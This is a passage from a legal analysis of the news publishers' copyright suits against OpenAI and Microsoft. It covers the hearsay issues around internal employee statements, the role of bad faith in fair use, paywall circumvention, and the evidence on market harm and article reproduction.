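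The publishers could try to show that Hecht's warnings reached OpenAI. A warning can prove that its recipient had notice of a problem, whether or not the warning was accurate, so this use isn't hearsay. But the publishers would need an email, a meeting or a witness connecting the document to OpenAI, and a date early enough to matter. None of the published excerpts shows that anyone at OpenAI read what Hecht wrote.

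The publishers could also argue that the companies were partners in the same conduct. Rule 801(d)(2)(E) covers statements that a conspirator makes during the conspiracy and to advance it, and some courts have applied the same idea to lawful joint ventures. The publishers allege that OpenAI bought a copy of the Bing index from Microsoft and that Microsoft secretly ran a web crawler for OpenAI. A sale alone would make Microsoft only a supplier, but the alleged crawler gives the publishers at least the start of an argument that the two worked together. Hecht's documents probably still don't meet the rule's requirements, because a person who calls a project theft is usually not trying to advance it. The publishers could respond that he was trying to fix the project so that it could continue.

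The crawler allegation could also support an argument based on agency. If OpenAI directed Microsoft's work on the crawler closely enough for Microsoft to be its agent, statements by Microsoft employees about that work might be usable as evidence against OpenAI. This argument could apply to messages from the engineers who built the crawler, but it would apply to Hecht's remarks only if the crawler was part of his job, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that it was.

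The book authors argue that Microsoft is vicariously liable for OpenAI's copying, according to PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Vicarious liability depends on control over the infringer and a financial benefit from the infringement. If Microsoft's control over OpenAI also amounted to agency, which is a separate test, Turley's memos might become usable against Microsoft. That would not make Hecht's usable against OpenAI, because an employer's statements don't automatically bind its agent. Microsoft argues that it did none of the downloading from LibGen, a pirate library, or of Books3, a collection of pirated books, according to PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026).

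The simplest solution might be to question Hecht under oath. OpenAI's lawyers could then cross-examine him, which would remove the main objection to hearsay. But in the case against OpenAI he would be an ordinary witness, limited to what he knew firsthand and to the opinions that Rule 701 permits. He could describe any of OpenAI's data collection he had seen, but his view that it was theft would be much harder to get admitted as evidence.

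Other Microsoft evidence is easier to use against OpenAI. Rule 803(6) allows routine business records as evidence against any party if a qualified person attests to how they were made and nothing suggests they are unreliable. Microsoft's click-through data may qualify, but a one-off strategy memo probably wouldn't. Nadella's deposition testimony could also be used against OpenAI if its lawyers attended the deposition or had notice of it. Lawyers can generally use a deposition at trial when the witness is more than 100 miles away, and Microsoft's headquarters are across the country from the court in Manhattan.

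### How the companies can object

At summary judgment, a party can object under Rule 56(c)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that the other side couldn't present its material at trial in any admissible form. The publishers would then have to show that the document is admissible as it stands or explain how they would present its contents in an admissible form at trial, perhaps by calling Hecht. They don't need to have him testify at the summary judgment stage.

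As of early December 2026, there was no public report that either company had objected to Hecht's documents. PayAuthors' summary of OpenAI's 37-page opposition of October 23 mentions no evidentiary objection. According to the summary, OpenAI disputed the ownership and registration of millions of articles and argued that the publishers confuse pretraining with web browsing.

This is weak evidence that nobody objected, because OpenAI's full brief is under seal. Lawyers in the Manhattan court also often put such objections in their responses to the other side's numbered list of facts, a separate document that reporters seldom read. Under the committee notes to the 2010 revision of Rule 56, a company that stays silent now can still object at trial. If any of the documents involved legal advice, attorney-client privilege would be a separate ground for objecting.

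If Stein considers Hecht's remarks, their ambiguity will help whichever side is opposing the motion. On the publishers' motion, he would have to accept a plausible reading in which Hecht was only predicting what critics would say, while on Microsoft's motion he would have to accept a plausible reading that favors the publishers. The remarks could therefore help the publishers get to trial without helping them win before trial.

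## Whether a company's own doubts count against fair use

A company doesn't lose a fair use defense because an employee thought the copying was unfair. The copier's beliefs aren't among the four factors in section 107. The Supreme Court once treated good faith as part of fair use, and the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, still requires judges to give bad faith some weight, though not much. In the leading cases, the bad faith was mostly about how the defendant obtained the work. Hecht's "mockery" remark fits those cases poorly because it is an opinion about the law, but the messages about the Times's paywall are a closer match.

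### The Supreme Court on good faith, 1985 to 1994

The idea that fair use requires good faith comes mainly from *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). The Nation, a political magazine, obtained the unpublished manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs without permission and rushed out an article that quoted at least 300 words from it, just before Time was due to print excerpts it had paid for. Time then canceled its deal and refused to pay the remaining $12,500.

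The Supreme Court rejected the fair use defense. Justice O'Connor wrote that the propriety of a defendant's conduct is relevant to the character of the use, that fair use "presupposes" good faith, and that The Nation had knowingly exploited a stolen manuscript. It's hard to tell how much this mattered to the outcome, because The Nation had also taken the most valuable passages of an unpublished book and cost its publisher a sale.

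Pierre Leval, then a trial judge in Manhattan, argued in a 1990 law review article that good faith should play no part in deciding fair use. In his view, fair use exists because some copying benefits the public, and the public benefits just as much when the copier acts in bad faith.

Four years later the Supreme Court cited Leval's article in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group had asked for permission, been refused, and released the song anyway. The music publisher argued that the request should count against the group. In a footnote, the Court left open how much a copier's state of mind matters but rejected this argument. It reasoned that the group might have asked only to avoid a lawsuit, and that a fair use needs no permission.

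That footnote is probably the closest the Supreme Court has come to ruling on evidence like Hecht's. A company can worry that it will be sued, or that it ought to pay, and still be within its rights. Conversely, *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case that the footnote cites, held that good intentions don't excuse copying that is otherwise infringement. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore can't win on fair use by showing that their employees sincerely believed the copying was fair, although a reasonable belief may help them against a charge of willfulness.

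### What binds Judge Stein

The Second Circuit dealt with bad faith directly in *NXIVM Corp. v. Ross Institute* (2004). NXIVM sold self-improvement seminars and made participants promise to keep its course manual confidential. One participant gave the manual to Rick Ross, who ran websites about cults, and he published two critical reports that quoted from it.

The appeals court said the trial judge should have considered more fully whether the defendants had acted in bad faith. If Ross knew that his access to the manual was unauthorized, or came from someone's breach of duty, that would weigh in NXIVM's favor. The court then assumed that he did know, counted it against him, and still found that NXIVM was unlikely to defeat the fair use defense. The reports used the quotations for criticism, and the court didn't think bad faith should be central to the analysis. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote separately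 that he would drop bad faith from the analysis altogether.

In *Swatch v. Bloomberg* (2014), the same court considered a recording of an earnings call that the watchmaker Swatch had held for invited analysts. Bloomberg, which wasn't invited, obtained the recording and sent it to its subscribers. The court was willing to assume that Bloomberg knew it was acting against Swatch's instructions, but gave more weight to Bloomberg's purpose of delivering financial news. It reasoned that limiting news organizations to authorized sources would cripple them. Because this reasoning protects news organizations, it is awkward for a newspaper to argue against.

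The Supreme Court returned to the issue in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform, to build its Android phone software. Oracle, which owned Java, had internal Google emails, including one in which an engineer concluded that the company needed to negotiate a license. The Court still ruled for Google. Justice Breyer found the skepticism about bad faith in *Campbell* justified and quoted Leval's line that "copyright is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved", but he declined to say whether good faith is ever a useful question.

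Because the Court left that open, *NXIVM* remains binding in Manhattan, and Stein can't declare bad faith irrelevant, though he can give it very little weight. OpenAI filed two opening briefs on September 4, one against the news plaintiffs and one against the book authors. Each cites *NXIVM* only once, in its discussion of market harm, and neither addresses the part about bad faith.

*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) makes it even harder to use an employee's opinion. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed a magazine to print Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Supreme Court described the first factor as an objective inquiry into what the user does with the original work, which the artist's stated intentions couldn't settle. By the same logic, how transformative pretraining is doesn't depend on whether OpenAI describes its purpose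 in noble terms or Hecht calls it theft.

Congress can also require a particular state of mind when it wants to, and Section 107 contains no such language about intent or knowledge. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, by contrast, forbids removing copyright management information only if the removal is intentional and the remover has reason to know that it will help infringement. OpenAI's motion cites a 2026 Second Circuit decision under that law, *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, in which an image site won because it had stripped data from every picture mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal information.

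### How two judges treated pirated books

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. Both had evidence that a company had knowingly taken books from pirate libraries, which is much more specific than a scientist's worry about public opinion, but they disagreed about what that evidence meant.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered the company's uses of books separately. He ruled that training the Claude models on books was fair use, calling it "spectacularly" transformative, and that scanning printed books the company had bought was also fair. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library, including books it might never use for training. Alsup held that this was not fair use. He doubted that any company could show it needed to download a pirated copy of a book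 it could have bought. Anthropic later settled with the authors, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

As OpenAI (2026) emphasizes in its motion against the book authors, Judge Vince Chhabria held in *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta's downloads had to be considered in light of their ultimate purpose, training its Llama models, and that they were transformative because the training was. In his view, calling the downloads piracy didn't help the authors suing Meta, because a fair use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful in the first place.

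Chhabria considered whether downloading the books from pirate libraries showed bad faith, but he found the law on the subject unsettled and didn't let it change the result. He also thought the source could matter if Meta's downloads had helped keep those libraries in business, but the authors had no evidence of that. Meta won largely because the authors offered so little proof of market harm, though Chhabria suggested that a stronger case about AI-written books flooding the market might succeed.

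Internal documents affected the outcome in *Bartz* because Alsup used them to establish what the pirated copies were for, not as admissions of wrongdoing. Anthropic's documents described a "general purpose library", so the company couldn't defend every copy as training material. OpenAI now argues that its case is different because there is no evidence that it downloaded books for any purpose except pretraining. If Microsoft's documents described a similar second purpose for the publishers' articles, they could hurt its defense whether or not the employees who wrote them thought the copying was legal.

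OpenAI described these as the only two court rulings on training language models with copyrighted books as of September 2026. None of the opening briefs from OpenAI or the book authors cites a Second Circuit decision on AI training. In the Third Circuit, the most relevant case is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. In February 2025, a trial judge in Delaware rejected fair use for Ross, which had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search tool that didn't generate text. The appeal was apparently still undecided in September 2026, since a headline listed under ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) says Ross had told the appeals court about the Justice Department's new filing. The appeals court's decision would not bind Stein either, but he would probably read it closely.

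### Justification and improper access

The publishers can argue that the internal statements show how weak the companies' justification for copying was. This is a better argument than saying the companies knew the copying was wrong. Under *Warhol*, a copier needs a justification for using someone else's work, particularly if the copy serves much the same purpose as the original. One accepted justification is that the copying was reasonably necessary for a new purpose.

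Together, these points make a reasonably coherent argument. Turley's word "substitutive" suggests that the products share the articles' purpose. The experts' alleged admission that the models didn't need news to generalize suggests that the copying was unnecessary, and the paywall "hack" suggests improper access. If all of that holds up, the companies got around the owner's restrictions to take text they didn't need and made something that competes with it. That argument would work even if everyone involved believed they were doing nothing wrong.

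The book authors make a similar argument about pirated books in the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026). They call OpenAI's downloads from the pirate library LibGen unjustified and say that courts must judge each act of copying independently. They allege that OpenAI employees knew at the time that the source was illegal. They also point out that when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, it renamed two collections from "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" to "Books1" and "Books2". The renaming suggests that someone at OpenAI expected trouble over where the books came from. That expectation is closer to the kind of knowledge that counted in *NXIVM* than anything Hecht is reported to have written.

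The US Copyright Office has taken a middle position that would help both groups. In a May 2025 report on AI training, it concluded that knowingly using pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use without being decisive. "Illegally accessed" could cover articles from behind a paywall. The report isn't binding, but it gives Stein a way to consider the messages about the hack, including the "ah nice" reply from OpenAI's president, without having to judge the president's character.

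"Justification" has a narrower meaning in the Second Circuit than the publishers might like, though. The court's main recent decision on it is *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which a subscription website had republished a photographer's picture without adding anything that would justify taking it. Leval, by then an appeals judge, wrote the opinion. He reviewed the reasons for copying that courts have accepted, such as commenting on a work or giving the public useful information about it. These are reasons a use might benefit the public, and they don't depend on the copier's motives. Leval had argued for decades that good faith is irrelevant, so he probably didn't mean to make it part of justification.

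OpenAI relies on the same decision. It argues that its pretraining is justified because it provides a valuable service without giving the public access to the copies. The experts' alleged admission challenges this argument more directly than Hecht's opinion does, because it concerns whether OpenAI needed the articles. But a model that can generalize without news might still learn more about the world with it. The legal standard is reasonable necessity, so the copying doesn't have to be indispensable.

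### What bypassing a paywall does to a fair use defense

Press coverage has made the paywall messages sound more decisive than they are. According to the headline of Davies and Guaglione's article, a paywall violation "eviscerates" the fair use defense. But *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of that article, attributes the word to Alan Chapell, a privacy consultant who was talking about Turley's "substitutive" remark. Chapell did say that deliberate circumvention would be a more serious problem for OpenAI. Another lawyer in the same summary thought the documents were damaging but not decisive, since courts have still found some AI training transformative.

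Getting around a paywall can be illegal in its own right. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and an owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. The publishers' summary judgment motion includes only one claim under the Act, which is about removed author names.

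A section 1201 claim would face some difficulties. Stein dismissed one from Ziff Davis in December 2025, holding that a robots.txt file doesn't control access because it is only a request that crawlers stay away. He compared it to a keep-off-the-grass sign. A paywall that withholds the text until a reader logs in is a real barrier. But some paywalls have sent the whole article to the reader's browser and then hidden it, and OpenAI could argue that this design barely controls access. The published excerpts don't show how the hack worked.

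Even a proven violation of section 1201 wouldn't automatically defeat fair use. Congress specified that the section doesn't affect defenses to infringement, including fair use. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit held that the anti-circumvention rules cover the act of bypassing digital protections, not what a person does with the material afterward. OpenAI could therefore be liable for bypassing the paywall and still have a fair use defense for training on what it found. The same distinction also helps the publishers, because that defense wouldn't excuse the bypass.

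That leaves bad faith under *NXIVM* as the main way for paywall evidence to enter the fair use analysis. Deliberately evading a paywall is a clear case of knowingly unauthorized access. But the work in *Harper & Row* and the manual in *NXIVM* were unpublished, while the Times had published its articles to millions of subscribers. The publishers would also have to overcome OpenAI's denial that it bypassed any paywalls, and show that particular articles were obtained that way. Evidence that one researcher evaded a paywall on a few pages wouldn't establish bad faith for millions of copies from other sources, such as Common Crawl.

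### One use or several

OpenAI replies that fair use depends on the use, and that acquiring text is just the first step of pretraining. Its best precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), another Leval opinion. Google had scanned millions of copyrighted books to build a search tool, and the authors argued that scanning was a separate, untransformative use. The Second Circuit considered the scanning in light of the search tool and ruled that it was fair use.

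OpenAI also cites two Ninth Circuit cases in which the source of the copies was questionable. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Sony complained that Connectix had downloaded an unauthorized copy of its PlayStation code, but Connectix still won. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the court found that a search engine's thumbnail images were fair use even though some of them came from websites that had posted the originals illegally.

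These cases show that a bad source doesn't automatically defeat a fair use defense, but not that the source never matters. Google got its books from libraries that owned them, so the Second Circuit had no reason to consider what would happen if Google had taken them. In *Perfect 10*, the search engine indexed whatever it found on the open web and had not chosen pirate sites as a source of free material. An OpenAI employee who looked for a way past the Times's paywall would have acted more deliberately.

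The publishers' answer comes from *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court analyzed only one use, a magazine license, and expressed no opinion on Warhol's other uses of the photograph. If Stein follows that approach, he could rule that training was fair while some of the downloading wasn't, much as Alsup did. Paywall evidence would then matter a good deal for the articles it concerned. But analyzing each use separately wouldn't make Hecht's opinion about the copying any more relevant.

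### The Justice Department's filing

The Justice Department sided with OpenAI on training. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on September 1, calls training on written works "exceedingly transformative" and compares it to Joan Didion typing out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. It also argues that requiring licenses would weaken the country's AI industry, and that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, most of which would go to established news organizations. This was apparently the first time the federal government had taken a position in the copyright cases over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), which notes that such a brief is only advisory.

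The filing doesn't mention good faith, bad faith or the internal statements, most of which were then still under seal. But the lawyers quote the Supreme Court's statement in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that copyright's main purpose is "not to reward the labor of authors" but to promote progress, which could serve as an answer to the phrase "theft of labor". OpenAI quotes the same passage.

On the question of access, the government helps OpenAI less than the headlines suggested. The department acknowledges that acquisition, training and output may each raise different legal questions, and it addresses only training. It insists that courts analyze each use separately because it wants to keep harm from chatbot outputs out of the ruling on training. It uses this argument against Chhabria's theory about flooded markets, which it calls "deeply flawed". But the book authors also want a separate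 analysis of the pirated downloads, which OpenAI says would be a mistake. Stein could accept the department's whole argument about training and still find that evading a paywall was an unfair way to get the articles.

The department also says that the Copyright Office's views deserve no deference, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. The publishers can make the same argument about the department's own views. The department is also an interested party in one respect, since it openly argues for the national importance of the AI industry. Stein must still apply *NXIVM*, regardless of either document.

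### How much the "mockery" remark can do here

As a legal opinion, the remark adds nothing that the publishers' lawyers can't argue themselves. They could instead offer it as evidence of bad faith, but it doesn't show the kind that concerned the Second Circuit in *NXIVM*, where Ross may have known that someone broke a promise by giving him the manual. The reported excerpt doesn't show that Hecht knew of stolen passwords, evaded paywalls or pirated files. He doubted a legal theory that many copyright lawyers also doubted. If such doubts counted against a company, its safest policy would be to forbid employees from discussing whether new products were legal, which would do little to help copyright owners.

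Stein may not have to work out what Hecht meant. The *NXIVM* court assumed the worst about the defendants and then asked whether it changed the outcome. Stein could likewise assume that Hecht sincerely believed Microsoft was abusing fair use, give that belief the slight weight the precedent allows, and decide the case on the four factors. He would also not have to resolve the disputes over hearsay and the scope of Hecht's job.

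The rest of the document could be more useful than the remark. If the remark was a comment on a plan to scrape news, as the Ars Technica report suggests, the document may describe what Microsoft wanted the articles for, whether it had considered licensing them, and whether it could have managed without them. Those facts bear on purpose and necessity, and they could hurt Microsoft as Anthropic's description of its library hurt Anthropic. The publishers seem to have a similar argument in mind. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) reports their argument that the warnings from Hecht and Turley show the companies knew their products would compete with the journalism they were using. Competition is relevant to fair use, but the publishers still have to prove that it happened.

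## Using the internal statements to prove market harm

The fourth fair use factor, market harm, doesn't depend on whether anyone at Microsoft thought the copying was wrong, so some less famous passages in the publishers' brief may help them more than Hecht's statements do. Turley's memo calling OpenAI's products "largely substitutive", the "doom loop" document and Microsoft's click-through figures all describe what happens to publishers when people get their news from a chatbot. Judge Stein could accept all of them as accurate without deciding that anybody acted in bad faith.

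The internal statements help prove market harm only if they show a harm that copyright law recognizes and that the copying at issue caused. Most of them are about chatbots that fetch current web pages, while the largest claim in the case is about pretraining. Readers may also stop visiting a newspaper because a chatbot told them the facts, which copyright does not protect.

### What counts as harm under *Google Books*

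The publishers' main obstacle is *Authors Guild v. Google* (*Google Books*). Google's search tool showed readers up to three snippets of a book, each three lines long, and the authors' experts recovered 16% of a book by searching repeatedly. The Second Circuit accepted that some people would read a snippet and then not buy the book. It gave the example of a student who wants to know the year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio. If a snippet from a biography gives the year as 1921, the student no longer needs the book, but the biographer has lost the sale only because the snippet supplied a fact, which copyright doesn't protect.

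Under that reasoning, a lost sale counts against fair use only if the copy gave people the author's protected expression, and the total effect must be "meaningful or significant". The court added that Google could have taken the date from the biography and answered the student's question itself, which is close to what OpenAI says Browse does.

The publishers' experts say ChatGPT substitutes for news content because it satisfies people's demand for information. OpenAI replies that the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Google Books*. It also quotes *NXIVM*, in which the same court said what matters is the effect of using the plaintiffs' expression, "not the effect of defendants' work as a whole".

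The publishers answer that a chatbot serves the same purpose as an article. Google's snippets were too scattered to read as a book, while a chatbot's answer is complete and often leaves the reader with no reason to look further. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers' motion quotes Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question". The quote supports the publishers' point about purpose, but it doesn't show that the answers contain anything they own.

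Other New York precedents help them more. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a company sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. OpenAI cites the case for the rule that copyright doesn't protect facts. The Second Circuit accepted that rule but held that most of the abstracts infringed because they closely followed the articles' structure and wording, and it rejected fair use. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), subscribers to a monitoring service could search recorded television news and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found that letting subscribers watch the clips was somewhat transformative but still ruled for Fox, because the service gave viewers Fox's actual broadcasts and deprived Fox of revenue it could have earned by licensing them.

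Much depends on how closely a chatbot's answers follow the articles. OpenAI points to a 2025 ruling in which Stein said that works aren't substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. But in October 2025 he let book authors pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* was similar enough to infringe. A detailed summary of a novel can take a good deal of protected expression because the novelist invented the plot. A summary of a news report takes mostly facts, though one that followed the structure and phrasing of a long investigative article could be closer to the Comline abstracts.

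### Testing "substitutive" and the "doom loop" against that standard

Turley was probably using "substitute" in the ordinary sense, in which a product that tells people the news is a substitute for a newspaper, since he was describing what ChatGPT's users do rather than making a legal judgment. His memos are good evidence that OpenAI expected publishers to lose visits, but they don't show whether users would be reading the publishers' sentences or only their facts. The memos are also predictions from early 2023, though they can still matter because the fourth factor covers potential markets, and a forecast from the person running the product deserves more weight than an outsider's.

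Nadella's testimony has a similar problem. *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a fuller version, in which he said that chatbots had substituted "giving you the information right there" for a visit to the source. The word "information" helps Microsoft, because *Google Books* allows a company to supply information.

The "doom loop" passage describes a more serious harm, the decline of publishing itself, but this could happen even if Copilot never repeated a phrase from an article. The closest legal doctrine comes from outside copyright. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), a news agency was taking the facts from a rival's stories and selling them as its own. The Supreme Court held that nobody could copyright the facts but stopped the practice as unfair competition. Later courts narrowed that doctrine severely. The Times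 and the Daily News group brought such a claim, and Stein dismissed it in April 2025 because federal copyright law displaces it.

The publishers therefore have to fit the "doom loop" into the fourth factor. Their best route is the Supreme Court's instruction in *Campbell* to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. A loop that damages "the entire web" sounds like that kind of widespread harm. OpenAI responds in a footnote that taking facts from the public internet causes no legally relevant harm, however many companies do it.

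### What the Copilot figures can prove

Microsoft's click-through figures are measurements, so they are harder to dismiss than a memo. Rijo reports that click-through rates in Bing Chat, as Copilot was then called, were lower than in ordinary Bing search by 87% to 93% for the Times's sites, 83% to 91% for the Daily News group's and 51% to 94% for Ziff Davis's. The widely reported figure of 94% is therefore the largest drop for any site. That site belongs to Ziff Davis, which also had the site with the smallest drop.

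Comparing click-through rates can overstate the visits lost to Copilot, because some people who ask Copilot a question would never have searched for the answer. According to Rijo, a Microsoft survey found that 37.2% of Copilot respondents would otherwise have used conventional web search. Suppose 10% of Bing users click a Times link when they see one, and 1% of Copilot users do. If Copilot shows the link 1,000 times, the Times gets 10 visits. If all 1,000 people had searched instead, it would have received 100, so the loss is 90. But if only 37.2% of them would have searched, it would have received about 37, so the loss is about 27. That is still most of the visits the Times would otherwise have received, but less than a third of the loss suggested by the click-through rates alone.

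The figures also don't show why people stopped clicking. A user who asks for a football score and one who reads a close paraphrase of an investigation each add a lost click, but only the second helps the publishers much in court. The publishers could separate the two by comparing Copilot's answers with the articles it linked to. If people clicked least when the answer was closest to the article's wording, that would suggest copied expression was replacing visits. If the wording made no difference, the facts alone were probably enough for readers.

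Click-through rates mattered in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a case in the same Manhattan court about a service that sent its customers excerpts from news stories. Meltwater compared itself to a search engine, but its customers clicked through to the AP's stories only about 0.08% of the time. The judge concluded that the service was replacing the stories more than it was helping people find them, and she rejected its fair use defense. Meltwater's excerpts were verbatim, however, so its customers were clearly reading the AP's expression.

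This evidence reveals little about pretraining, because a model that answers from its training alone shows no links and so has no click-through rate. In its brief against the book authors, Microsoft (2026) says that courts must judge each product built on a language model separately, and that a ruling in favor of training wouldn't make all of them lawful. That position separates the Copilot figures from the training claim, but it means Microsoft has to defend Copilot separately. The publishers are now pressing their grounding claim only against Microsoft, so the figures do concern the company and product at issue in that claim.

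The publishers can still try to connect the figures to training. Copilot can't write an answer without a pretrained model, and OpenAI itself asks Stein to judge the gathering of text by its ultimate purpose. If he considers the training that followed the downloading, the publishers can ask him to consider also the products that followed the training, which now answer questions about the news. OpenAI would have to explain why he should stop at training.

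Other figures in the brief are weaker evidence of market harm. Rijo reports that 87.78% of ChatGPT users visit no outside website during a search, against 26.91% for Google. But UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a publicly available website. The two Google figures probably measure different things, so the contrast with ChatGPT depends heavily on the definition used. Among Times subscribers who use ChatGPT for news, 36% said they no longer needed news from the Times at all, but they were still subscribers when they answered. The brief also contrasts the 1,500 pages OpenAI scraped per visitor sent with Google's 18, but that ratio measures how much OpenAI takes, not how many readers the publishers lost.

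### How often the chatbots reproduce articles

The reproduction studies examine whether users see the publishers' wording, which the traffic figures don't show. The results in this table come from the defendants' court filings, including the results of tests that the publishers' experts ran.

| What the experts tested | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim reproductions, or 0.00012% |
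| ChatGPT conversations | Publishers' experts | Rates from 0.000002% (The Intercept) to 0.00011% (the Times and Daily News group) |
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | OpenAI's expert | No reproductions in more than 68,000 outputs |
| More than 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles, one from each outlet | OpenAI's expert | An average of 2.3% of the text |
| More than 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Publishers' experts | Partial text from fewer than 2.6% of the works, averaging under 4.4% of each |
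| 8.2 million Copilot conversations that mention the publishers' websites | Publishers' expert | 59,545 share at least 16 words with news content used for grounding |

The search of 20 million conversations is the best public evidence of what ordinary ChatGPT users saw. At the rate it found, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim passages, spread over millions of articles. The two longest passages that OpenAI mentions from the publishers' analyses were 29 and 43 words. Passages that short and rare seem unlikely to draw many readers away from a newspaper. But most ChatGPT conversations aren't about news, so the rate among those that are must be higher. The publishers also want this sample excluded because of the deleted logs, and OpenAI's filter against reproducing text presumably suppressed some matches. The 88 million older logs that the court ordered OpenAI to hand over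 predate the filter, so they would be a better test of what the models did without it.

The study's result of zero among 710 articles is less conclusive than it sounds. When none of *n* randomly chosen items has some property, the true share can still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. Here that is 0.42%, or roughly 45,000 of the 10.8 million asserted works. OpenAI also says there is no evidence that it trained on about 4.5 million of those works. If the expert drew his sample evenly from the whole list, around 300 of the 710 articles may never have been in the training data, and a model would have had little chance of reproducing them.

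The adversarial test used prompts designed to make the model repeat text. It shows that extraction is difficult even for someone who is trying, but 19 articles is a very small sample. The 2.3% average could mean that the model reproduced a little of every article, or that it reproduced nearly half of one and none of the others.

The publishers' 250 million prompts show what the models can be made to produce. That is evidence that the models store some articles in some form, which could matter to whether training itself made lasting copies. It is weak evidence of market harm, because no reader would get the news this way. OpenAI compares the 4.4% figure with the 16% that experts extracted in *Google Books*, but the comparison is loose. In an 800-word article, 4.4% is about 35 words, or roughly the opening sentence. The judge in *Meltwater* recognized that a news story's opening can contain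 the heart of the story, but for most articles, reading one sentence isn't a substitute for reading the whole article.

Memorization also seems to vary widely between works. In the book authors' case, an expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts and got matching text in 0.53% of attempts. The longest passage was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, according to OpenAI (2026). Only three passages were longer than 300 words, and all of them came from a George R.R. Martin book. Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so a news article that hundreds of websites had copied might be more likely to be memorized than the averages suggest.

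The Copilot result is the most useful to the publishers. The figures in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) work out to a match in about one conversation in 138, thousands of times the rate in the ChatGPT sample. The two rates aren't directly comparable. Microsoft says the Copilot conversations were selected because they mentioned the publishers' sites, and the 16-word overlap used for Copilot is a looser test than the verbatim reproduction used for ChatGPT. Some of the matches may also be quotations from politicians or other people, which the newspapers don't own. But one would also expect grounding to raise the rate, since the chatbot has the article's text available as it writes. An expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting found another 51 instances of what Microsoft calls "substantial overlap".

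Microsoft argues that its case is stronger because matches were this rare even in a sample chosen to contain them. This is a reasonable argument about Copilot's general purpose, but a less convincing defense of the 59,545 answers, any of which could infringe if it copied enough of an article.

All of these tests check for matching words. A chatbot that retold an article paragraph by paragraph in different words would pass them all, even though the retelling might infringe under *Comline*. The studies are therefore a much better answer to the accusation that the chatbots repeat articles word for word than to the accusation that they paraphrase them too closely.

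### Avi Goldfarb's traffic study

OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, used data on individual internet users to see whether people visited the publishers' websites less after they began using ChatGPT, and found no effect. There wasn't enough individual data for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he analyzed their overall traffic and also found no effect.

This is a better design than comparing a newspaper's traffic before and after ChatGPT's launch, because much else changed in those years. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but that period begins seven months before ChatGPT's launch, and Google changed its search results during it. Following individuals let Goldfarb separate ChatGPT's effect from trends that affected everyone.

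OpenAI acknowledges that the publishers' experts criticize the study, but its public brief doesn't give their reasons. The method has some clear weaknesses. Early ChatGPT users may also be unusually interested in news, and growing interest could hide a loss of visits. If visits vary a lot from month to month, the study could also miss a small effect, so a finding of no effect only rules out effects large enough for it to detect. Visit counts also don't measure licensing fees.

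The study doesn't contradict Microsoft's click-through figures. Goldfarb examined ChatGPT, while the figures are for Copilot. A person might also get an answer from a chatbot without clicking and still open the Times's website every morning out of habit.

OpenAI cites the publishers' finances to support the study, including the Times's record subscriber numbers and 3.5% growth in Ziff Davis's revenue in 2025. But a company can grow while losing sales it would otherwise have made. The publishers' results are also more mixed than OpenAI's brief suggests. PPC Land reports that Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health business by $54.8 million in August 2026 as advertising revenue fell. Neither the growth nor the write-down shows what effect chatbots had.

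According to OpenAI, the publishers have offered no traffic study of their own. A randomized experiment could provide one. PPC Land mentions an experiment of this kind in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8%. A similar experiment with Copilot would be much stronger evidence than a comparison of two products with different users.

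### Who has to prove what

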